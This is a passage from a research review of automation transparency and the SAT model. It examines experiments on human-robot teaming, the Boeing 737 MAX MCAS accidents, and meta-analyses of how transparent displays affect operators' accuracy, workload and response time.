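The displays changed what students thought and understood, but did not reliably change their scores. Students reported the most effort and frustration when the interface gave them no information. They understood their partner's intentions and actions best with the mixed display, but felt clearest about what the robots were doing with the central one. Overall trust was highest with the peripheral display.

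The difference in scores was not significant (p = 0.135), and with only nine pairs the experiment could have detected only a large one. Scores also rose from game to game as people learned to handle the robots, and Patel and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant difference to this learning effect. They add that training could not prepare the students for the noise and failures of real machines. Pairs that moved to the game with no information after using a fuller display scored the same or worse, so the fuller displays may have helped, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

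The students could watch the robots even when the screen showed no information, which may be the biggest difference from a simulated planner. Someone who can see that a robot has stopped against a box does not need a display to find that out. A display is more useful when the robot is out of sight, so a physical test in one room covers the conditions in which transparency adds least.

Patel and colleagues mapped their features onto the SAT levels, but their experiment does not test those levels. The central and peripheral displays each had features assigned to Levels 1, 2 and 3, so the experiment mainly compared where on the screen the information appeared. Patel and colleagues also assigned the text log to Level 3, although it recorded what the partner had just done and contained no forecasts.

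In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found that similar inconsistencies are common. Researchers had put the same kind of content at different levels, even within the Army's own programme and sometimes within one interface. They concluded that it would be "premature to accept SAT as either verified or validated". By verification they mean checking that a display expresses the model, which has to come before testing whether the model predicts performance. Without a common way of building a Level 3 display, a result from one simulator is hard to check in another, let alone on a physical robot.

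As in the squad robot research, participants in Patel's experiment did not have to accept or reject recommendations, so their trust ratings cannot be checked against reliance.

### The same mission on a screen and on foot

*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation with reality, with support from the US Army's ground vehicle centre. Fourteen people guarded computer servers in two real university buildings, and another 14 did the same job in an on-screen copy of the buildings. The copy used the real floor plans and the same robot speed and patrol routes, and it matched each participant's walking speed.

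Small patrol robots searched the server rooms and sent a phone alert when they detected an intruder. An intruder needed 30 seconds at a keyboard to hack a server, so participants had to reach the room in time. They also had to keep the servers from overheating. They could cool a server remotely from a monitoring room, but above 80°C they had to walk to it. Each person completed three 15-minute trials.

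The averages were similar in both settings. Scores for protecting the servers were 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 in the simulation. Trust, situation awareness (measured with SAGAT) and overheating did not differ significantly either. But with groups of 14, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or more. The results rule out a very large gap between simulation and reality, but not the moderate differences that transparency experiments usually look for.

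People doing the task on screen reported more mental demand, and people doing it in the buildings reported more physical demand. In the last trial, overall workload was higher in the buildings, at 70 out of 100 against 58 on screen, but the difference over all three trials was not significant. If a simulator study finds that a fuller display adds no workload, that result may therefore not hold for a soldier who has to read the display while moving.

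Participants in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room, where they could watch the video feeds, and left when they had to. Those using the on-screen version patrolled and tried to guess where the next intruder would appear. Participants in the buildings described the robots as tools, and one called them "glorified security cameras", while those using the on-screen version more often called them assistants or teammates. The researchers who coded the interviews knew which group each person was in, so these descriptions are less reliable than the measurements.

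The interviews also suggest that trust had a different basis in each setting. People working on a screen trusted the robots because the alerts had been accurate, while people in the buildings often wanted to see an intruder for themselves even after an alert. If that holds more widely, people with the same score on a trust questionnaire can differ in how much they check, and checking leads operators to reject wrong advice. A simulator study could then overstate how readily soldiers would follow a bad plan, at least when they have some way to check it.

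Dallas and colleagues also found that people with better situation awareness were better at stopping intruders and controlling temperature on the screen. In the buildings, they found no significant link between situation awareness and performance, though the SAT model relies on one. In a real building, knowing where the intruder is may not help someone who can't walk there in 30 seconds.

This finding is uncertain, however. Dallas and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and did not test whether the links differed between them. In the buildings, the standardised coefficient for awareness on stopping intruders was −1.85. A magnitude that far above 1 usually means that the predictors are too strongly correlated for the analysis to separate their effects, which is likely with only 14 people. The screen result is more plausible in size but comes from just as few participants.

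Every participant had the same information about the robots, so the experiment provides no direct evidence on whether the effects of transparency carry over from a simulator. It does suggest that a better display could matter more in reality than in a simulation where moving takes little effort, because people who stayed by the monitors to avoid tiring walks depended heavily on what the monitors showed. A better display could matter less in reality for someone who is walking and has only a phone to look at. Testing this would require an experiment that gave both groups a plain and a full display.

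### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide. Neither crew could work out what the aircraft was doing. Much of the discussion has been about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly.

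Skraaning and colleagues interpret the accidents through two opposite meanings of "transparency". In human factors research, including the SAT model, an operator can see into a transparent machine. In fields such as computer networking and the remote operation of machines, a user sees through a transparent system because it works so smoothly that it seems not to be there. To avoid confusion, they propose the term "apparency" for the first meaning.

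MCAS was transparent only in the second meaning. Boeing had designed the MAX to differ as little as possible from the previous 737, which limited new certification and pilot training, and MCAS was meant to work unnoticed in the background. Skraaning and colleagues reproduce emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that this was deliberate. Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe developed the argument in a journal article, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*. They call the accidents a catastrophic failure of transparency and draw lessons for nuclear power and other industries.

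A case like this provides evidence that no laboratory can, because the crews were professionals, the danger was real, and the designers made their decisions under commercial and regulatory pressure. It shows that hiding automation from trained operators can contribute to a disaster. One way this happens is that the automation acts on bad data, and people who do not know it is acting have to diagnose the result. The case also shows that designers may hide automation for reasons unrelated to the operator's workload.

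We can't tell from the MCAS accidents how much a display would have helped, because the flights can't be repeated with MCAS visible and the accidents had several causes, including the faulty sensor reading and the pilots' training. The crews' confusion also began before MCAS activated, so an extra indication would have competed for attention with other problems. This could matter, since the aviators in Vogl's experiment who had the explanatory panel were worse at reporting what had been automated, particularly when the system acted without their approval.

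Accident analyses also leave out flights where hidden automation worked unnoticed. Modern aircraft have a lot of automation that pilots do not watch, and showing all of it would make the few items that matter hard to find. To estimate the benefit of revealing a function like MCAS, researchers would have to compare crews who could see it with crews who could not, in both normal flights and failures.

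MCAS is also an imperfect example of the agents that the SAT model describes, because it did not propose a plan, give reasons or wait for approval. It more closely resembles the component-level automation in Skraaning and Jamieson's Experiments 1 and 2, where transparency helped licensed crews. The accidents and those two experiments are fairly strong evidence that operators should see what automation is doing to the machine they control. They are much weaker evidence that a robot teammate should also explain its reasoning and forecasts, the part of the model that Experiment 3 came closest to testing.

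## What the reviews and meta-analyses find about accuracy, workload and response time

Researchers have combined the results of transparency experiments at least six times since 2017. Most of the reviews concluded that fuller displays improve decisions without adding much to operators' workload, but the strictest statistical analysis could not establish that these displays improve performance on average.

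### Six syntheses

Bhaskara reviewed five studies in 2017, all from the Army group that had proposed the SAT model. Showing the agent's reasons usually improved decisions, but adding further information did not reliably improve them more. In a 2020 follow-up review of five studies, Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft found emerging evidence that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent. They also found that transparency might increase mental effort, but the only evidence was pupil size in one study. That same year, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson reviewed five studies, two of which were also in the other 2020 review. They assessed how well the studies supported four models of transparency, including the SAT model, and judged the validation of those models incomplete or inconclusive.

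Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir later searched much more widely for *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), narrowing 1,714 articles published between 2000 and the start of 2021 to 17 studies, nine of them military. They grouped the studies by what participants had to do. When people responded to an agent's proposals, fuller displays mostly led them to accept more correct proposals and reject more incorrect ones, without raising workload. When people supervised a system and could step in, the results also leaned towards a benefit. When people only watched, there was too little evidence to say much about performance.

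Two meta-analyses, which convert the results of separate experiments to a common scale and average them, came out in 2023. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) drew on 81 studies, the most of any synthesis. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft) cites this meta-analysis, along with the 2020 and 2022 reviews, for the view that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without requiring more time or effort.

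In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) found 46 eligible experiments but could pool only ten for the comparison she reported. The average effect on task performance was too uncertain to conclude that performance improved. She concluded that there is little evidence that designers can generalise transparency as a principle from one system to another.

| Synthesis | Evidence | Method | Performance | Workload and time |
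|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara, 2017 | 5 studies | Narrative | Reasons usually help, further layers do not reliably | Ratings unchanged, time mostly unchanged |
| Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, 2020 | 5 studies | Narrative | Emerging evidence of more accurate use | Possible effort cost in one study |
| Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020 | 5 studies | Narrative | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| van de Merwe and colleagues, 2022 | 17 studies | Systematic search, results tallied | Better when people answer proposals or supervise | Workload mostly unchanged, time mixed |
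| Sargent and colleagues, 2023 | 81 studies | Meta-analysis | More accurate use | No cost found |
| Rajabiyazdi, 2023 | 10 experiments pooled | Meta-analysis | No average gain established | Not pooled |

Three reviews rely on one laboratory's work, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Bhaskara's 2017 review includes the base-defence experiments by Mercado and Stowers and the squad-robot experiment by Selkowitz, and van de Merwe and colleagues describe the same test-beds.

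### Counting results and averaging them

Van de Merwe and colleagues gave each study an arrow for each outcome, pointing up, down or both ways for no effect, and then looked for the overall direction. This method, often called vote counting, treats a study that found no significant difference as evidence of no effect, though a small study can easily miss a real one.

Suppose a fuller display slightly increases workload, and ten experiments each have a 30% chance of detecting the increase. On average three will find it and seven will not, so a reviewer who simply counted the results would report that workload is usually unaffected. Running more experiments of the same size would make this wrong conclusion look better supported. Pooling the data from all ten would probably reveal the increase.

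Each study also gets a single arrow, which can't show mixed results. Van de Merwe and colleagues list an experiment with an agent called "the Recommender" among those in which transparency improved decisions. From the description, this appears to be the 2021 work by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe as showing that more transparency made decisions worse. Both accounts could be accurate if one added layer of transparency improved decisions and another made them worse.

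Van de Merwe and colleagues did not average results across studies because some of the original papers gave full statistics and others gave almost none. One paper used two workload measures but did not report the results of either.

Rajabiyazdi did average. She calculated an effect size for each experiment, the difference between displays in standard deviations, from its design, its sample size and its F statistic (the usual test result when comparing conditions). She then took a weighted mean, using a model that allows the true effect to differ from one experiment to the next. She also planned for a prediction interval, which estimates the effect that a new system might have. Written out, the two intervals are

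confidence interval = mean ± 1.96 × *SE*

prediction interval = mean ± *t* × √(*τ*² + *SE*²)

where *SE* is the uncertainty in the mean, *τ* is how much the true effects vary between experiments, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of experiments.

Suppose ten hypothetical experiments have a mean effect of 0.30, with *SE* at 0.10 and *τ* at 0.30. The confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50, so transparency helps on average. But *t* is about 2.3 for ten experiments, so the prediction interval runs from about −0.43 to 1.03, and the next system built on the same principle could easily make its operators perform worse. An army buying one particular planner should care more about the prediction interval, because it estimates the range of effects for a single new system.

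Rajabiyazdi writes on a page titled *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that she "cannot conclude" that transparency improves performance on average in studies comparable to her ten. This doesn't mean that transparency has no average benefit, since ten experiments with varied results may be too few to show one.

### Which studies counted, and what they measured

Van de Merwe and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed articles and excluded technical reports, a format in which the Army laboratory published the SAT model. They reported that no study in their sample found worse decisions with more transparency, but their six studies of people responding to proposals do not include an Army experiment that did find this.

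In that experiment, which Bhaskara covers, Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages. An agent sometimes recommended a change of route. The plainest display showed only the recommendation, and the next added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they saw the reason. A third display also gave the age of the report behind the reason, and acceptance of wrong recommendations rose again, to a level not reliably different from that with the plainest display. A review that omits this experiment misses the clearest case in the Army's programme of extra information undoing a gain.

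Rajabiyazdi required each experiment to be a randomised controlled trial, to involve uncertainty and some vulnerability, and to make one of three comparisons she had defined beforehand. The comparison she explained in detail was between a display with one additional type of information and the same display without it. Thirty of the 46 experiments measured task performance, but she could not include most of them in the pool of ten because they reported their results incompletely or in a form she could not use, or were not comparable with the rest.

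This rule is sensible for finding out which information helps, but it discards a lot of evidence and may do so unevenly, since researchers often report non-significant differences less thoroughly. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias or the quality of the experiments. Of her ten experiments, one was in the group with highly skilled participants and eight were in the intermediate group, so they can't show whether expertise changes the effect.

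Van de Merwe and colleagues also use "performance" for several different measures, including decision accuracy, response time, detection of alarms, items found in a search and participants' ratings of their own work. Decision accuracy itself can mean the share of right plans accepted, the share of wrong plans rejected, or both. A display that only makes people more likely to accept plans can therefore count as a success if the reviewer recorded only correct acceptance. Bhaskara found only two studies that measured correct rejection, and one of them, the convoy experiment, merged it with correct acceptance.

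The Australian team's pooled analysis avoids this problem by scoring acceptance and rejection separately, but only for one laboratory's task.

### Three meanings of "high transparency"

Bhaskara labelled the displays in the five studies she reviewed as low, medium, high or very high in transparency so that she could compare them. The low displays were much alike and the medium ones all added the agent's reasons, but the high ones had little in common.

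| Experiment | What the "high" display added to the reasons | What the addition did |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado, base defence | The agent's uncertainty | People rejected more wrong plans |
| Wright, convoy | The age of the report | People accepted more wrong recommendations |
| Selkowitz, squad robot | Projected outcomes | People understood and predicted the robot better |

The three experiments tested three different additions, so an average over this column would not describe any display, and the table is not evidence that "high transparency" is unpredictable. Telling people that fog might slow a vehicle gives them a reason to doubt the plan, but being told that a report is an hour old is harder to use because they have to decide for themselves whether an hour matters. Bhaskara notes Wright's comment that the age of the report seemed to create ambiguity, even though it was not meant to convey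 doubt.

Rajabiyazdi faced the same difficulty with a larger set of experiments. She wrote "Transparency is a mess" on one slide, and on the next she asked whether researchers are comparing apples to bananas. She then built a logic model, a diagram of what a transparent display contains and how it is supposed to affect people, and used it to decide which experiments to group together. Future experimenters could describe their displays in the same terms, which would help more than averaging the existing results again.

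### The stacking problem

All 17 studies in van de Merwe's review used displays that added information at each step, so the kind and amount of information changed together. If people do better with Level 1+2+3 than with Level 1+2, the forecast may have helped them, or they may have benefited from having more information to check against their messages. If they do worse, the forecast may have been misleading, or the screen may have been too full.

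Bhaskara explained the convoy result by suggesting that too much information can take operators out of the loop and make them complacent. But the display had gained only one short line, "Time of Report: 1 [h]", and the ambiguity of that line seems a better explanation than overload. The experiment can't settle this, because no group saw an equally short line with a clear meaning.

Rajabiyazdi's comparison of displays with and without one type of information reduces the problem by identifying what was added, but doesn't eliminate it, because the display with the added type still shows more information.

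Several designs would separate the two:

- A factorial design would switch Level 2 and Level 3 on and off independently, giving the displays 1, 1+2, 1+3 and 1+2+3. The experimenter could then see what a forecast adds with reasons and without them. Selkowitz's participants each used four displays, so this would take no more sessions than researchers have already run.
- A matched-amount design would compare two displays with equal numbers of words and symbols, one with a forecast and the other with further reasons or with facts already shown elsewhere.
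- A replacement design would keep the amount fixed and swap one kind of information for another, as a designer with a small screen has to do anyway.

The 1+3 display matters most because it is the one suggested in the SAT model for operators short of time. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested it. The cumulative designs in the 2022 review could not test it either, because they never showed level 3 without level 2.

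Rajabiyazdi's own experiment came closer to separating the effects of different kinds of information, though in a factory setting. She asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge the condition of hydraulic components with a machine-learning aid. As an explanation, the aid displayed a graph of how much each measurement had counted toward its result, a set of decision rules, or both. None of these explanations had a detectable benefit for reliance, trust, workload or task success. With 24 people she could have missed a moderate effect, but the design is worth copying.

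### Workload

Few experiments have supported the 2014 prediction that workload would rise with transparency. Three of the studies in Bhaskara's 2017 review measured workload with the NASA-TLX, and none of them found a difference. Two studies in van de Merwe's review found an increase. One tracked people's eyes and found that they looked at the display for longer when it showed more information. The other used the NASA-TLX with people steering a robot around a track. The increase came mainly from the question about physical demand, perhaps because participants counted reading as physical work. Several studies found a decrease, including the two nuclear experiments on component automation and one in which an automated wingman explained how it was supporting the pilot.

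Some results outside the reviews are contrary. Bond reports an experiment with three levels of transparency in which participants became overwhelmed as the level rose, while their fishing performance and situation awareness did not change. Results on explanations of AI systems in general are also mixed, with some studies finding less workload, some more and some no difference.

The many findings of "no difference" are weak evidence that transparency costs nothing. How weak depends on the size of the experiment. In a within-subjects design, the smallest effect that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

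*d* = 2.8 / √*n*

where *n* is the number of participants and *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. With 53 participants, a little under the size of the main squad-robot experiment, this gives about 0.39. If the true increase were 0.2, the experiment would have only about a 30% chance of finding it. A reliable test for an increase that small would need about 200 people.

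If people's individual changes on the 100-point NASA-TLX have a standard deviation of 15, the experiment with 53 people could reliably detect only a change of about 6 points or more. Even if the two displays came out exactly equal, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 4 points lower to 4 points higher. Gegoff and colleagues found a 4.6-point drop in workload among 193 people, and an experiment with 53 people would miss a change of that size about four times in ten.

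Between-subjects experiments are less able to detect differences than within-subjects ones. With 15 people in each group, as in Boyce's pilot, the difference has to be about one standard deviation for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it. Correcting for multiple comparisons among three or four displays lowers that chance further.

Mercado's claim that transparency brought benefits without adding workload is stronger than a non-significant difference can support. To show that transparency does not add workload, an experimenter should decide beforehand how large an increase would matter, and then show that the confidence interval excludes an increase of that size.

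The Australian experiments provide better support, with larger samples and repeated reductions in workload. But their fuller display spared participants some arithmetic, so the reduction probably won't carry over to a display that adds sentences without saving the operator any work.

### Understanding against effort

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) offers a way to measure how much information an explanation contains. The study looked at how to explain what an agent values. Such an agent often scores each situation with a weighted sum of the situation's features. An explanation can list every feature or group the situations that the agent treats alike.

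The information bottleneck is a method for choosing the groups. Call the features X, the agent's score Y and the grouped explanation Z. The method looks for the Z that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

I(Y;Z) is how much information the explanation gives about the score, and I(X;Z), its complexity, is how much detail the explanation contains about the features. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The designer sets β, the penalty for each bit of detail.

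For example, suppose a robot distinguishes eight equally common kinds of ground but gives them only four different scores, two kinds to each score.

| Explanation | Complexity | Information about the score | Value when β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0.5 |
| Four groups, one per score | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.0 |
| Two groups, good and bad | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |

Listing all eight kinds gives the operator an extra bit to take in without helping them better predict what the robot will do. Two groups are even easier to take in, but the operator can no longer tell a fair score from a very good one.

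Sanneman and colleagues tested whether people's experience varies with these quantities in two tasks, one about navigating a grid and one about collecting samples by colour. In both, more complex explanations were associated with higher NASA-TLX workload scores. People also understood the agent less well when an explanation had higher distortion, meaning that its groups predicted the agent's score less accurately. This held in both tasks for a feature-based measure of understanding, but only in the grid task for a measure based on the agent's behaviour. Sanneman and colleagues note that the explanations in the colour task were harder to visualise, so how an explanation is drawn matters as well as its number of bits.

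Their participants were learning what an agent values, which is quite different from accepting or rejecting its advice under threat, and a correlation across explanations does not show which display is best for a given operator. Still, the method fits the mixed workload findings well. A fuller screen can reduce effort if it replaces many details with the few that affect the decision, but it should add effort if it includes distinctions operators don't need. Measuring bits would also help with the stacking problem, since experimenters could match two displays on complexity and change only what the information is about.

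### Response time

Findings on response time conflict more clearly. Bhaskara summarised her 2017 review as showing no apparent effect, but in one of the three studies she drew on, people spent longer at each checkpoint with fuller displays. Her summary also did not include Stowers and colleagues' finding of slower responses. Among studies of proposals, Van de Merwe and colleagues counted one in which people slowed down, two in which they sped up and one with no difference. The Australian experiments since then mostly found faster decisions.

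The pattern makes sense if a display saves time when it does a step for the operator and adds time when it gives the operator more to read, as Gegoff's 2025 experiment suggested. Faster responses are not always better, though, because people would have spent some of the time saved in the experiment by Loft and colleagues checking the agent.

Where a display does slow people down, the delay can be set against the accuracy it buys. A delay is worth accepting when

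gain in accuracy × cost of a wrong decision > extra time

with the cost expressed in seconds. In Mercado's experiment, adding uncertainty to the agent's reasons raised overall accuracy by about 6.5 points. It did not measurably slow people down, but suppose it had cost three seconds. The display would pay for itself if a wrong choice lost more than about 46 seconds. If the comparison is with the plan alone, where the gain was about 18 points, the threshold drops to about 17 seconds. Sending a boat by the wrong route usually loses many minutes, so in base defence a delay of this size would be cheap.

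This calculation fails when there is a deadline. If an operator has 15 seconds to respond to a drone and needs 14 with the plain display, a display that adds three seconds would make the response too late. Tatasciore and Loft found that a fuller display improved accuracy even with a 12-second limit, but they used a type of display that tends to save time. A text-heavy one might have done worse.

### From situation awareness to performance

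The SAT model assumes that a better display improves awareness and that better awareness improves decisions, but few experiments have measured both steps. Of the 17 studies in van de Merwe's review, nine measured situation awareness, and only five measured awareness, workload and performance together. Only one of the six studies in which people responded to an agent's proposals measured awareness. It found an improvement on SAGAT but not on a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness. Such ratings may mostly reflect confidence.

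Research outside transparency gives some idea of how strong the second step is. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. The type of task was more strongly associated with awareness than any other factor it examined.

This supports the model's assumption, but the effect of any one display on performance could be small. Suppose that "moderate" means a correlation of about 0.3, as it often does, and that a new display raises awareness by half a standard deviation. If the display affected decisions only through awareness, and the whole association were causal, performance would rise by 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15 standard deviations. An experiment with 53 people would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting that. A study could therefore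 find that awareness improved but performance did not, as some have, even if the model is right.

The correlation between awareness and performance may also overstate how much awareness helps. Skilled and attentive people probably know more about what is going on and also perform better, which would produce a correlation even if giving someone more awareness did nothing. The meta-analysis covers awareness of situations in general, whereas the SAT displays are meant to improve awareness of one agent. An operator can know exactly what a planning agent intends and still not have the report that shows its plan is wrong.

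Transparency could improve accuracy without improving awareness of the agent, since Mercado's participants may simply have used the display as a checklist. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure each participant's awareness of the agent and score the advice that participant accepted and rejected.
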